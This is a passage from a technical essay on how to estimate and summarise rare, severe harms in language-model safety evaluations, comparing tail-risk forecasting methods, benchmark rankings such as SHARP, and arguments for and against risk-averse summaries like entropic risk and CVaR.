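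The forecasts cover three measures of deployment risk. Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability of any query, aggregate risk is the probability of at least one harmful output, and behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold, such as 50%. In the main tests, the queries were requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, and samples of 100 to 1,000 queries were used to forecast results on 10,000 or more. The table gives the average error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a factor of ten. The baseline fits a normal distribution to all the scores, not just the top ten.

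| Measure | Extreme value forecast | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Aggregate risk, from 1,000 queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The forecast of worst-query risk was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the baseline. Forecasting too high is the safer error, because a low forecast could lead to an unsafe release. Most of these tests used the probability of one fixed harmful sentence as an easily computed stand-in for harm. In a smaller test that sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the average error in worst-query risk was only 0.17 orders of magnitude.

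A tenfold error in the forecast catastrophe rate greatly changes the entropic risk. For model B at θ = 0.5, the entropic risk is 0.286 with the correct rate, 0.042 with a forecast ten times too low, and 1.82 with one ten times too high. Averaging several forecasts helps, and it halved the error for behaviour frequency.

The extrapolation assumes that the top ten scores already follow the straight line that holds further out. Jones and colleagues checked this over at most three orders of magnitude, but extrapolating from 1,000 test queries to a billion deployment queries spans six. A jailbreak that works through a different mechanism from any in the test would not lie on the line. Jones and colleagues also assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and note that attackers may adapt their queries to the model.

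### Sequential simulation

The probability of a rare event can be easier to estimate through a chain of more common ones. If one prompt in ten produces a severity above some level, and one in ten of those exceeds a higher level, then one prompt in 100 exceeds the higher level. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea in a method called RARETRAP. The method tests 1,000 random prompts and keeps the worst 100. It then makes small random changes to these, accepting only changes that keep the severity above the current level. The resulting 1,000 prompts define the next level, and the process repeats until it reaches the target.

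They applied it to excessively long answers and to endless repetition, which waste computing power. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the levels were 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens, and 33.5% of the last group reached the target of 20,000. The estimated probability is therefore 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about 3.4 in 10,000. At medium effort, with a target of 6,000 tokens, the estimate was 2.3 in 10,000. Each estimate took 3,700 evaluations, and the same number of ordinary samples would have contained about one such answer. Where the behaviour was common, 200 evaluations were enough.

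Unlike the importance sampling above, RARETRAP needs only a model's replies, so an outside evaluator can use it. The severity score must rise gradually towards the target, as answer length does but a harm score of 0, 1 or 10 does not. The worst tenth of model B's inputs consists mostly of harmless replies that all score zero, so the method has no increase in score to follow. An evaluator could try a finer score, such as a judge's estimate of how close a reply came to disclosing something dangerous, if that score rises before a catastrophe.

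The estimates also depend heavily on the prompts. RARETRAP uses a second language model to turn random numbers into prompts, and changing that model altered some estimates by up to two orders of magnitude. Eshra and colleagues therefore present the results as a common test for comparing models, not as rates to expect in deployment. In four comparisons with ordinary sampling, the average estimates fell inside the 95% confidence intervals, but these comparisons did not cover much rarer events.

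Parulekar and Liu used a related method on the internal activations of small transformers to estimate probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. It usually did better than the best alternative when their scoring rule penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally. The alternative tended to overestimate, and could do better when the rule penalised underestimates much more. The evaluator can choose this balance, and the rule still gives a finite penalty to an estimate of zero. There is a good case for using the more pessimistic estimator for catastrophic harm, because missing a danger is usually worse than raising a false alarm.

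### Choosing where to spend queries

When a model works in several steps, an evaluator may be able to restart it at a chosen step instead of running the whole task each time. Bourigault and colleagues use this in a method called tail-influence sampling. The evaluator first runs a small pilot study to estimate how much the randomness at each step contributes to the error in CVaR, then divides the remaining queries among the steps in proportion to those contributions, measured as standard deviations. On a standard navigation problem, this reduced the mean squared error by 76% compared with complete runs with the same query budget.

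Like the sample of 313 inputs, the pilot can miss a rare but serious outcome. If this happens at some step, the method gives that step too few queries. In tests where language models answered exam questions and then reviewed their answers, the basic method did worse than an equal division of queries for two of six models. A safer version averages the tail-based division with one based on how often each step occurs. It reduced the error to between 6% and 9% of the error from an equal division. Its mean squared error is guaranteed to be at most twice the best achievable in the long run, but not for small budgets.

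### Upper bounds on tail risk

An evaluator can report an upper bound that the true risk is unlikely to exceed, instead of a single estimate. Chen and colleagues use such a bound in conformal tail risk control, a method for deciding which replies a model may give. For each possible cutoff on an automatic harm score, the method calculates an upper confidence bound on the CVaR of the worst human ratings among the replies that the cutoff allows. It then selects the loosest cutoff for which the bounds at that cutoff and at every stricter one are within the target.

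The guarantee holds however poorly the automatic score matches human judgement, although a poorer match makes the model discard more replies. In an experiment on toxic language, the researchers generated 40 replies from Llama 2 7B to each of 10,000 prompts, then used 60% of the prompts to set the cutoff and the rest to test it. They used a toxicity classifier in place of human raters and a deliberately biased copy of it to provide the automatic score. CVaR stayed within the target at levels 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9.

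The bound that Chen and colleagues prefer adds a multiple of the estimated standard error to the sample CVaR. It is valid only in large samples and assumes a continuous range of scores, so it can fail for model B. If 313 inputs include no catastrophes and at least four minor failures, which happens in more than a quarter of samples, every input in the worst 1% scores 1. The estimated standard error is then zero, and the supposed 95% upper bound on CVaR at level 0.99 is 1, while the true value is 1.9. Chen and colleagues also describe bounds that hold in samples of any size. The one based on the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality would give 10 here, which is correct but uninformative because 10 is the top of the scale.

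### Inputs outside the sampled distribution

All of these methods estimate risk for the distribution that supplied the inputs. Importance sampling measures rare responses to requests the evaluator already has, extrapolation predicts the results of more queries of the same kind, and RARETRAP searches only among prompts that its generator can produce. Chen and colleagues state that their guarantee may fail when the mix of prompts changes.

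A small gap in coverage can hide as much catastrophic risk as the evaluator has measured, or more. If 1% of deployment inputs are of a kind that the test could never have drawn, and one in ten of those causes a catastrophe, they add 0.1 percentage points to the overall catastrophe rate. That is as much as all of model B's known catastrophes contribute, and sampling a million more inputs from P would not reveal any of these additional catastrophes.

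## What published evaluations show about rankings

Models A and B swap ranks because one fails often and mildly while the other fails rarely and badly. Published evaluations contain few such pairs. Models that do more harm on average usually also have worse tails, but the evidence is thin, and only one of the studies below compares the mean with a tail summary of harm across inputs.

### Eleven models in SHARP

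That study is *SHARP*, which tests 11 models on 901 socially sensitive prompts. Three judges (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) score each reply from 0 to 1 for bias, unfair treatment, ethical problems and unreliable claims, without knowing which model wrote it. After combining the judges, the benchmark merges the four scores h₁ to h₄ into an overall harm

H = 1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)(1 − h₃)(1 − h₄),

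and then takes L = −ln(1 − H), which it calls the cumulative log-risk. The table gives the mean of L and its CVaR at level 0.95. The last column, calculated from the other two, is the approximate share of a model's total log-risk that comes from its worst 5% of prompts.

| Model | Mean | CVaR | Share from worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.158 | 1.69 | 54% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.449 | 3.78 | 42% |
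| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.463 | 3.50 | 38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.560 | 3.87 | 35% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.589 | 3.90 | 33% |
| GPT-4o | 0.748 | 4.52 | 30% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1.209 | 5.29 | 22% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 1.296 | 5.73 | 22% |
| Mistral Large | 1.322 | 5.99 | 23% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.968 | 7.93 | 20% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.154 | 8.40 | 19% |

Of the 55 pairs among the eleven models, only one changes order between the mean and CVaR. Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a slightly lower mean than Gemini 1.5 Pro but a higher CVaR, because more of its log-risk comes from its worst prompts. Even this reversal is uncertain. The 95% intervals for the mean are 0.39 to 0.52 for Claude and 0.40 to 0.52 for Gemini, and those for CVaR are 3.30 to 4.25 and 3.15 to 3.83. The gap of 0.014 in the mean is far too small to rank the models with any confidence, although overlapping intervals don't prove that they are equal,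 especially when both answered the same prompts.

SHARP's example of a "decision flip" is a different pair, gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-Chat, but they rank seventh and eighth on both the mean and CVaR, so no decision flips. DeepSeek-Chat is 7% higher on the mean and 8% higher on CVaR, so the relative gap is only slightly wider in the tail, although the paper describes the means as nearly identical and the tails as materially different. The 95% interval for the difference in CVaR runs from −0.23 to 1.25, so the data don't establish which model has the worse tail.

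No pair of models in the table fits the abstract's further claim that models with similar average risk can differ more than twofold in tail exposure. Whenever one model's CVaR is more than twice another's, its mean is at least 2.8 times as high. Across all 11 models, the highest mean is almost 14 times the lowest, while the highest CVaR is only five times the lowest.

SHARP does show that many differences in the tail are real. It resampled the prompts 10,000 times, using the same resampled set for every model, and recalculated the difference in CVaR for each pair of models. For 44 of the 55 pairs, the 95% interval excluded zero. The pairs it couldn't separate were mostly neighbours in the ranking, so the paper recommends sorting models into tiers and rejecting those whose CVaR exceeds a set limit. In this data, a limit on the mean could admit the same set of models as any CVaR limit outside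 the range 3.50 to 3.78. A CVaR limit within that range would accept Gemini 1.5 Pro and reject Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which no limit on the mean could do.

### The log transform

SHARP's mean already includes risk aversion because it averages L = −ln(1 − H) instead of H, so the comparison is less informative than it looks. If all four harm scores rise from 0.5 to 0.9, H rises only from 0.94 to 0.9999, but L more than triples, from 2.8 to 9.2. As a disutility function of H, L has an Arrow–Pratt coefficient of 1/(1 − H), which is 1 for a harmless reply and 10 for one with H = 0.9.

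The transform alone reverses the order of one pair, Mistral Large and DeepSeek-Chat. Mistral Large has the lower mean H (0.413 against 0.434) but the higher mean L. Comparing the mean of H with the CVaR of H gives three reversed pairs instead of one: Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro again, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-235B, and DeepSeek-Chat and Mistral Large. In two further pairs, both models have the same CVaR to three decimal places.

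Those extra reversals are weak evidence that the models' tails differ. Ten of the 11 models have a CVaR of H between 0.962 and 0.998, because nearly every model scores near the top of the scale on its worst prompts. The three reversals depend on differences in CVaR of 0.004 or less. The log transform removes this ceiling, but it also builds an assumption about severity into both columns of the table.

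Other choices in the evaluation matter as much as the choice between mean and CVaR. SHARP reports rank correlations for several variations, which can be converted into the number of reversals among the 55 pairs of models. Moving the CVaR level from 0.95 to either 0.90 or 0.975 reverses one pair. Removing GPT-5.1 from the judges reverses none, but removing either Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro reverses three. Both of those judges are also among the models tested.

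### Entropic risk over judges and raters

No published safety evaluation appears to report entropic risk across inputs as its headline figure. Entropic risk does appear one step earlier, where evaluators combine several opinions of the same reply. SHARP merges its three judges' scores for each kind of harm with the formula

τ ln[(exp(x₁/τ) + exp(x₂/τ) + exp(x₃/τ))/3], with τ = 0.2.

Machine-learning researchers call this log-sum-exp. It is the entropic risk of a score drawn at random from the three judges, with θ = 1/τ = 5. If one judge gives a reply 1 and the others give it 0, the combined score is 0.78, against an average of 0.33. If the scores are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, the combined score is 0.32, barely above the average of 0.30. The formula therefore departs from the average mainly when one judge flags a serious harm that the others miss, or raises a false alarm.

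SHARP also tried τ = 0.15 and τ = 0.25 (θ of about 6.7 and 4), and the CVaR ranking stayed the same. However, the published values move in the wrong direction. Entropic risk can't fall as θ rises, so a smaller τ should give the same or higher harm. Yet for all ten models in the sensitivity table, both the mean and CVaR are lowest at τ = 0.15 and highest at τ = 0.25. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, goes from 8.36 to 8.45. Perhaps someone swapped the labels, or perhaps the software has a sign error and gives the most weight to the most lenient judge, which would defeat the purpose of the formula. Even a sign error might have little effect on the ranking, since an individual judge's score typically differs from the average of the three by only about 0.05.

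Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DARC*, use entropic risk to choose between replies. A language model writes several candidates, and each candidate gets a set of satisfaction ratings R from different people, or from a reward model (a model trained to predict such ratings) applied to slightly reworded versions of the reply. The method favours the candidate with the highest value of

−(1/β) ln E[exp(−βR)],

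where β is the risk aversion and the expectation is over the ratings. This is minus the entropic risk of −R, so a reply that most raters like and a few hate can lose to one that everybody finds acceptable. When there are several reward models, the researchers apply the same formula again across them. By the Donsker–Varadhan formula, each step protects against an unfavourable mix, of raters in one case and of reward models in the other.

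The human evaluation compares 13 ways of producing a reply. Here the mean rating and the average over the worst 10% of prompts give different orders much more often, for 22 of the 78 pairs of methods. The method rDPO, which trains the model to tolerate noisy preference labels, has the highest mean, 8.17, but ranks seventh on the worst 10% of prompts, with 7.20. A version of DARC has the highest average on those prompts, 7.62, and a mean of 8.08.

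This result shows that reversals can be common, but it is weak evidence about safety. The ratings measure satisfaction, and many of the methods differ by only a few hundredths of a point. Several methods trade some average quality for consistency by design, which makes reversals likely. Developers don't usually design competing models that way, but a developer choosing between safety treatments for a single model could face a similar trade-off.

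### More samples for each request

Angell and colleagues found that the ranking of two models depended on the number of samples. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B were level when each model gave only its most likely answer. Under repeated sampling, the researchers report, Llama had failed on fewer requests than Qwen until about 1,000 samples, when the order reversed. After 10,000 samples, Llama had failed on 74.0% of requests and Qwen on 63.9%.

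Rankings cross in this way when one model's failures are concentrated on fewer requests. A developer worried about ordinary misuse might prefer Llama, while one worried about automated attacks would prefer Qwen.

The study's five models make ten pairs, and the other nine pairs had the same order for the single most likely answer as after 10,000 samples. Llama-3.2-1B was the least safe both times and Olmo-3-7B the safest. The per-prompt results in *Stochastic CHAOS* are consistent with this. Its 70-billion-parameter Llama model kept about 70% of prompts at a risk below 0.15 even with eight samples, and it had a wider low-risk region than the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model.

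Rewording a request can change a comparison between models more than resampling it does. Angell and colleagues estimated how likely two models were to give a harmful answer when asked how to make someone feel inferior because of their gender. The probability was about one in seven million for Llama-3.1-8B and zero for Qwen2.5-7B. With the most harmful of 25 paraphrases for each model, it was 0.14% for Llama and 14% for Qwen, so the model that had looked safer was now 100 times as likely to give a harmful answer. This suggests that comparisons of rare failures can be fragile when they use only one wording per request, but it is a single request chosen as an illustration and doesn't show how often paraphrasing reverses the overall ranking.

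### The worst categories

A summary can also focus on the categories where a model does worst. *Red Teaming Large Reasoning Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested 26 models, including reasoning models, which are trained to write out long chains of reasoning, and the models developers built them from. The safety tests contain 780 prompts in ten categories, such as violence, self-harm and cybercrime. The main conclusion is that reasoning models are generally less trustworthy than their counterparts, and the researchers checked whether this depended on averaging over categories.

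The safety ranking was the same under each summary. The reasoning models were worse by 2.9 on the mean over categories, 2.1 at the median, 8.2 on the average of the worst three categories and 11.3 on the single worst. The gap was also in the same direction under two other quantiles and on a set of high-risk categories that experts had picked without seeing the results. The same held for truthfulness and efficiency.

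This tests the average difference between two groups, so it can't show how often individual models change rank. Even on the ordinary attack success rate, the reasoning model was worse in nine of the 12 pairs, better in two and equal in one. The summaries also treat each category as a single observation. The score for the worst of ten categories is CVaR at level 0.9 over categories, but that category may contain none of the worst individual replies if these are scattered among otherwise safe categories.

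Individual models in the study do change order when ranked by their worst category. OpenAI's o1 has an overall attack success rate of 38.4%, compared with 51.7% for GLM-4-9B. In the five categories with published results for both, each model does worst on copyright violations, where o1 fails on 97% of prompts and GLM-4-9B on 69%. Ranking by worst category would therefore favour GLM-4-9B on these five. Few people would call that ranking more cautious about severe harm, because o1 is safer on violence, self-harm, sexual crime and economic crime. A model's worst category is the one where it fails most often, and those failures may be among the mildest.

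Two models in the study also swap ranks depending on the metric, for reasons unrelated to tails. DeepMath-Zero complied with more attacks than DAPO-Qwen-32B (72.3% against 64.4%), but averaged about half the toxicity over the same five categories (0.23 against 0.48). The toxicity scores come from Perspective API, a classifier for abusive language that could give a low score to polite, accurate instructions for a serious crime, so the attack success rate is probably the better guide to danger.

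### Ranking by stochastic dominance

Nitsure and colleagues proposed ranking models by relaxed stochastic dominance in 2023, well before the other studies. Their first experiment compared 12 models on 5,000 instructions, using eight automatic measures of how closely each reply matched the expected one. Flan-T5 ranked close to last under dominance but sixth by mean win rate, the average share of comparisons that a model wins. A win rate ignores the margin, so a model can do well on it while failing badly whenever it loses.

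That is a good argument against win rates, but it doesn't show that a tail summary would rank models differently from the mean. The mean also takes margins into account, so it might have put Flan-T5 near the bottom too. The experiment also measured how well models followed instructions, not harm.

The second experiment measured the toxicity of five models, each of which completed about 20,000 prompts ten times. On the full set of prompts, first-order dominance, which compares quantiles, gave the same ranking as second-order dominance, which compares averages over the tail. MPT-30B was the least toxic and Llama 2 70B the most. When the classifier scored the prompt together with the completion instead of the completion alone, Falcon-40B rose from fourth place to second, overtaking two Llama models.

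### How often the order changes

The table counts the reversals in the studies that let every pair be compared. It includes changes to the measurement as well as to the summary.

| Study | Change | Pairs that reverse |
|---|---|---|
| *SHARP* | Mean to CVaR of log-risk | 1 of 55 |
| *SHARP* | Mean to CVaR of harm before the log transform | 3 of 55, and 2 tie |
| *SHARP* | CVaR level from 0.95 to 0.90 | 1 of 55 |
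| *SHARP* | One judge removed | 0 or 3 of 55 |
| Angell and colleagues | Most likely answer to any of 10,000 samples | 0 of 10, and 1 tie breaks |
| Nitsure and colleagues | First-order to second-order dominance, toxicity | 0 of 10 |
| Nitsure and colleagues | Completion alone to prompt and completion, toxicity | 2 of 10 |
| Zou and colleagues | Mean to CVaR of satisfaction | 22 of 78 |

For harm, using a tail summary has rarely changed the order of models, and the few changes involve models whose scores are barely distinguishable. The most likely reason is that safety training tends to improve a model's worst replies along with its typical ones, so the mean and the tail summaries usually rank models the same way. An evaluator with data like SHARP's would probably gain more from checking the judges than from replacing the mean.

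However, none of these studies could have found a pair like models A and B. Harm in SHARP is common, with an average H ranging from 0.10 for the safest model to 0.61 for the least safe, and the worst 5% of prompts means about 45 replies. A model that causes a catastrophe on one input in a thousand would have a 41% chance of causing none across SHARP's 901 prompts. The toxicity experiment had enough completions to catch such a model, but its classifier measures offensive language and wouldn't reliably detect a catastrophe. Reversals may therefore be more common among the rare, severe failures that people designed these summaries to capture, but the published rankings don't show whether they are.

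## Whether a harm summary should be averse to risk

Better test data can't settle whether to give catastrophes extra weight, because that is partly a question of values. People who favour a risk-weighted summary can argue that harm scores understate catastrophes, that rare disasters become serious at scale, or that inputs in deployment will differ from those in the test. These arguments support different summaries, and some don't support applying an exponential to each reply's score.

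### Severity weights

If a catastrophe scores 10 and a minor harm scores 1, mean harm treats one catastrophe as only as bad as ten minor harms. Few people would accept that, so the evaluator seems to need a summary that gives severe harms more weight than the mean does.

The obvious objection to a risk-averse summary is that the evaluator should correct the harm scores and keep the mean. Evans and Verlander (1997), in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, took this view of industrial accidents and recommended minimising expected disutility. Entropic risk ranks models by the mean of exp(θX), so the mean of suitably corrected scores can always give the same ranking. At θ = 0.5, the evaluator would score a catastrophe as 227 and leave minor harms at 1, which gives a mean of 0.05 for model A and 0.237 for model B. The corrected score is also easier to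 dispute, because a reader can object that 227 is too high without doing the algebra needed to object to a θ of 0.5.

Entropic risk therefore ranks models the same way as a mean with well-chosen scores. Under CVaR, however, the weight given to a reply depends on how bad the model's other replies are. Models C and D swapped places under CVaR when both gained the same catastrophes, and no rescoring of individual replies could make a mean do that. Someone who accepts expected utility will count this against CVaR. Shortfall risk is in between. Requiring it to be at most zero is the same as limiting the mean of ℓ(X), but it generally doesn't rank models the way any one mean does.

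This use of the exponential need not involve any attitude to uncertainty. Jongejan (2008), in *How safe is safe enough?*, a thesis on Dutch safety policy, illustrates this with a common measure of accident risk that raises the number of deaths in each accident to a power α, multiplies by the accident's frequency and adds up the results. Many people interpret α as risk aversion. Following work by Bedford, Jongejan instead treats accidents of each size as a separate kind of event with its own disutility. When accidents are rare, the total disutility is approximately the same sum, but α now measures how much worse one large accident is than several small ones. In the same way, exp(θx) can represent how bad a reply with a score of x is.

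Someone still has to choose the weights, and older fields haven't agreed on theirs. Jongejan reports that most estimates of the value of preventing one death in industrialised countries fall between 1 and 10 million euros, depending on the method and the risk. He argues that analysts who settle on a single value make a decision that belongs to politicians, and he prefers to show how the result changes with the value. An evaluator who replaces θ with explicit weights faces the same disagreement, but over quantities people can understand.

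### Large deployments and independent failures

At a billion queries a day, a catastrophe with a one-in-a-million chance per query happens about a thousand times a day. Mean harm already accounts for this, since multiplying it by the number of queries gives the expected total. A defender of the mean can add that if the queries are independent, the total hardly varies, so there seems to be little risk to be averse to.

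Samuelson examined this kind of reasoning in *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963). He had offered his lunch companions a coin-toss bet in which they would win $200 or lose $100. One colleague refused, saying he would feel the loss more than the gain, but offered to take 100 such bets. Over 100 bets, the chance of coming out ahead is above 99%, but the largest possible loss rises from $100 to $10,000.

Samuelson proved that this pair of choices is inconsistent with expected utility if the colleague would refuse a single bet at every level of wealth he might reach along the way. After 99 bets he would refuse the last one, whatever he had won or lost so far, so 100 bets are worse for him than 99. By the same argument 99 are worse than 98, and so on down to none.

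An evaluator with a fixed θ meets Samuelson's condition exactly, because exponential risk aversion doesn't depend on how much harm has already occurred. Entropic risk therefore ranks models the same way for a million queries as for one, so such an evaluator has no reason to switch to the mean just because there are many queries.

But the argument also works in reverse. At θ = 0.5, a million queries to model B have an entropic risk of about 286,000, while the actual total has almost no chance of exceeding 22,000. The entropic risk is this high because it is dominated by deployments with about 129,000 catastrophes instead of the expected 1,000, and the probability of such a deployment has more than 200,000 zeros after the decimal point. It would be absurd to choose a model on that basis, and anyone who agrees has a good reason to reject θ = 0.5 as an attitude to risk in the total and, by Samuelson's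 argument, in a single reply.

The argument about severity still holds, because the law of large numbers makes model B's thousand catastrophes predictable but no less severe. If θ = 0.5 means only that a catastrophe is as bad as 227 minor harms, the evaluator can rescore each reply and add up the scores, which gives about 237,000 for model B and 50,000 for model A.

An evaluator whose risk aversion isn't constant could reject model B for one query and accept it for a million, which is impossible with an exponential disutility function. Samuelson himself warned that a long series of bets can be worth accepting if single bets become acceptable at higher levels of wealth and losses don't become infinitely bad at lower ones. *Adding Risks* (Ross, 1999) goes further and argues that accepting long series of good bets is consistent with expected utility and quite common.

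Samuelson thought his colleague should have asked for 100 bets of $1 against $2. An insurer with more ships has more to lose in total, and each owner becomes safer only if the insurer also divides the losses among more owners. Economists have applied a similar argument to governments. Jongejan describes a theorem by Arrow and Lind that a government should be neutral to risk because each taxpayer bears only a tiny part of any loss. Critics reply that some public projects cost each person a lot, and that losses may come when national income is already low. A more basic difficulty is that many of the harms in a safety evaluation, such as death, can't be shared as financial losses can. A developer who averages harm over all queries before applying the exponential calculates as if the losses were divided, even though every victim bears the whole harm.

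### Common causes and irreversible harm

All of this assumes that failures are independent. Suppose instead that model B's catastrophes all come from a flaw that appears in one release in 100 and makes 10% of that release's replies catastrophic. The average catastrophe rate is still 0.1%, but a million queries to one release now produce either no catastrophes or about 100,000.

Mean total harm is about 20,000 in both cases. With θ = 0.00001 applied to the total, entropic risk is also about 20,000 if failures are independent, but about 550,000 if they share this cause. The same θ would make no practical difference to the ranking of single replies.

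A single reply from a randomly chosen release has the same score distribution as before, so the difference won't show up in any summary of single replies, however risk-averse. The concern that failures share a cause is a good reason to be averse to risk in a deployment's total harm, but not to apply an exponential to each reply. The evaluator has to estimate how failures cluster, and testing one release won't reveal that, because 99 times in 100 it would show no catastrophes.

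A harm that can't be undone may need only a higher score for that reason alone, though irreversibility seems to strengthen the case for risk aversion. Samuelson noted that someone at bare subsistence, for whom any loss is almost infinitely bad, might refuse his bets however many they were offered. But if every death is equally bad and equally permanent, the evaluator can still add up the deaths.

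Adding up harms doesn't work if the first catastrophe is so destructive that a second would make little difference. The evaluator should then care about the probability of at least one catastrophe. Over a million queries, this probability is almost 100% if model B's failures are independent and 1% if they come from the faulty release. Common causes therefore make an irrecoverable event less likely, even though they make very large total harms more likely. An evaluator who cites both correlated failures and irreversible harm as reasons for caution should say whether they are concerned about large totals or a single irrecoverable event.

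### A different mix of inputs

Deployment inputs will also differ from test inputs. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes methods for anticipating misuse as immature, partly because a model's abilities depend on how people prompt it and which tools they connect to it.

Entropic risk offers some protection, but perhaps against the wrong shift. It penalises unusual mixes of inputs, although an attacker may be able to produce them easily, and it can't include kinds of input that the test left out. If the evaluator knows roughly what might change, it is better to test that directly. For example, model B's mean harm rises above model A's when catastrophic inputs become four times as common and everything else stays the same. A developer can investigate whether such a change is plausible, perhaps by looking at what happened to similar requests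 after earlier releases, which is much easier than investigating whether θ should be 0.2 or 0.3.

The evaluator could also report mean harm under several named mixes, such as ordinary use, use with web access and red teaming.

### Mistakes by the judge

A practical objection to the exponential is that it needs accurate numbers, while judges often only rank harms by severity. In the benchmark by Dimino and colleagues, for example, judges rate a disclosure as low, medium or high in severity, and the scoring formula gives these ratings equally spaced weights. Mean harm also depends on the numbers chosen, but the exponential is far more sensitive to them.

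The exponential also magnifies mistakes. Suppose an evaluator tests model A on 1,000 inputs and finds minor harm on 50, but the judge wrongly gives one harmless reply a score of 10:

| Summary | Correct scores | One mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Mean harm | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| CVaR at level 0.99 | 1 | 1.9 |
| Entropic risk, θ = 0.5 | 0.064 | 0.33 |
| Entropic risk, θ = 1 | 0.082 | 3.14 |
| Maximum | 1 | 10 |

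At θ = 1, one false alarm gives model A the same entropic risk as model B. Missed catastrophes have a smaller effect. If the judge scores a tenth of model B's catastrophes as zero, model B's entropic risk at θ = 0.5 falls only from 0.286 to 0.26.

Small random errors don't cancel out either. If the judge adds an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation σ to every score, entropic risk rises by θσ²/2. The ranking doesn't change if σ is the same for every model. But if σ is 1 for model A and zero for model B, perhaps because model A writes longer and vaguer replies, model A's entropic risk at θ = 0.5 rises by 0.25, to 0.314, and it ranks as worse than model B.

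Only a few replies strongly influence the summary, so people can check every top-scoring reply by hand, which removes most false alarms with little work. They should also check a random sample of low-scoring replies, since rereading the top ones can't uncover a catastrophe that the judge missed.

A panel of judges helps if the evaluator combines their scores before applying the exponential. Suppose one of three judges gives a reply 10 and the others give it 0. At θ = 0.5, averaging the scores first makes exp(θx) 5.3, while averaging the three exponentials gives 50. Dimino and colleagues count a disclosure as harmful only if at least two of their three judges agree. If each judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies and their mistakes are independent, the panel wrongly flags about 0.03%. Language models probably make many of the same mistakes, so the real improvement will be smaller. A majority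 vote can also overrule the only judge able to recognise a dangerous recipe, which is another reason to have a person read the disputed cases.

### Choosing and reporting θ

An evaluator who still wants to use entropic risk should choose θ by deciding how many minor harms a catastrophe counts as. On a scale where minor harms score 1 and catastrophes 10, counting a catastrophe as 100 minor harms gives a θ of about 0.39, and counting it as 1,000 gives 0.69. The evaluator can then check whether the exponential fits by considering a harm of intermediate severity. At θ = 0.39, a failure with a score of 5 counts as about 13 minor harms. If the evaluator thinks it should count as 30, they should either change the failure's score or set the weights directly and drop θ.

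There is no accepted value for how averse to risk a harm summary should be. Ziosi and colleagues give examples from older industries, where regulators set limits based on likelihood and severity. In US aviation, a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight hour. Developers of the most advanced AI models mostly use capability thresholds instead, which trigger safeguards when a model can perform certain tasks. These thresholds don't set how many small harms count as much as one large harm.

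One θ may not suit every use. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, argue that no single level of risk aversion is likely to suit all applications and users, and they train a language model whose level can be adjusted after training. It seems reasonable to be more cautious about medical advice than about fiction. But if developers can choose their own θ when comparing their models with competitors' models, they can also choose the winner:

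| Choice | Model A | Model B | Safer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 0.3, catastrophes score 10 | 0.058 | 0.074 | A |
| θ = 0.2, catastrophes score 10 | 0.055 | 0.043 | B |
| θ = 0.3, catastrophes score 8 | 0.058 | 0.045 | B |
| θ = 0.3, all scores halved | 0.027 | 0.017 | B |

Model B's developer could defend any of the last three rows, since none looks suspicious by itself. The developer could also add inputs that are almost certain to be harmless. At θ = 0.5, adding three such inputs for every original one lowers model B's entropic risk from 0.286 to 0.076. If both models get the same extra inputs, their ranking stays the same, but model B now passes a fixed limit of 0.1. Mean harm has the same weakness. Ziosi and colleagues warn that companies may similarly exploit thresholds and definitions in regulation to reduce their obligations.

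Established standards call for setting risk criteria before an assessment begins. Evaluators should likewise fix the risk-aversion parameter θ, the score for each kind of failure, the input mix and the rule for combining judges before seeing any results. This would remove much of the scope for choosing them to get a preferred result. Ideally the developer wouldn't make these choices alone, since it can often guess which ones will favour its model.

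A θ fixed in advance may still be a poor choice, so the evaluator should also report entropic risk over a range of values. For models A and B, the curves would cross at about 0.25, and readers could see that the ranking depends on how heavily they weight catastrophes. The report should also include mean harm, the number of severe failures and the number of inputs tested. Without those two counts, readers may not be able to tell whether the curve depends on a single reply at high θ, or whether the test was too small to find any catastrophes.

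When there are only a few possible scores, it is better still for the evaluator to publish how many replies received each one. Three counts describe everything about model B's results except which inputs caused which harm, and readers can use them to calculate the mean, CVaR or entropic risk with their own weights. A single θ is then needed only to apply a rule, such as a limit for release.

Organisations need to summarise harm in the same way if their results are to be compared. Jongejan found that five Dutch cost-benefit studies of health and safety measures counted harm in different units, including deaths, hospital admissions and lost years of healthy life. Discount rates ranged from 1% to 7%, and some studies didn't test whether another rate would change their ranking of options. Each study could be useful for its own problem, but their results were hard to compare. Safety evaluations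 that used different values of θ would also be hard to compare.

### Limits on industrial accidents

Regulators of dangerous industries have long experience with rules that give large accidents extra weight. They often plot the number of deaths, n, against F(n), the yearly frequency of accidents that kill at least n people. A frequency-number criterion is a line that this curve should stay below:

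F(n) ≤ C/n^α.

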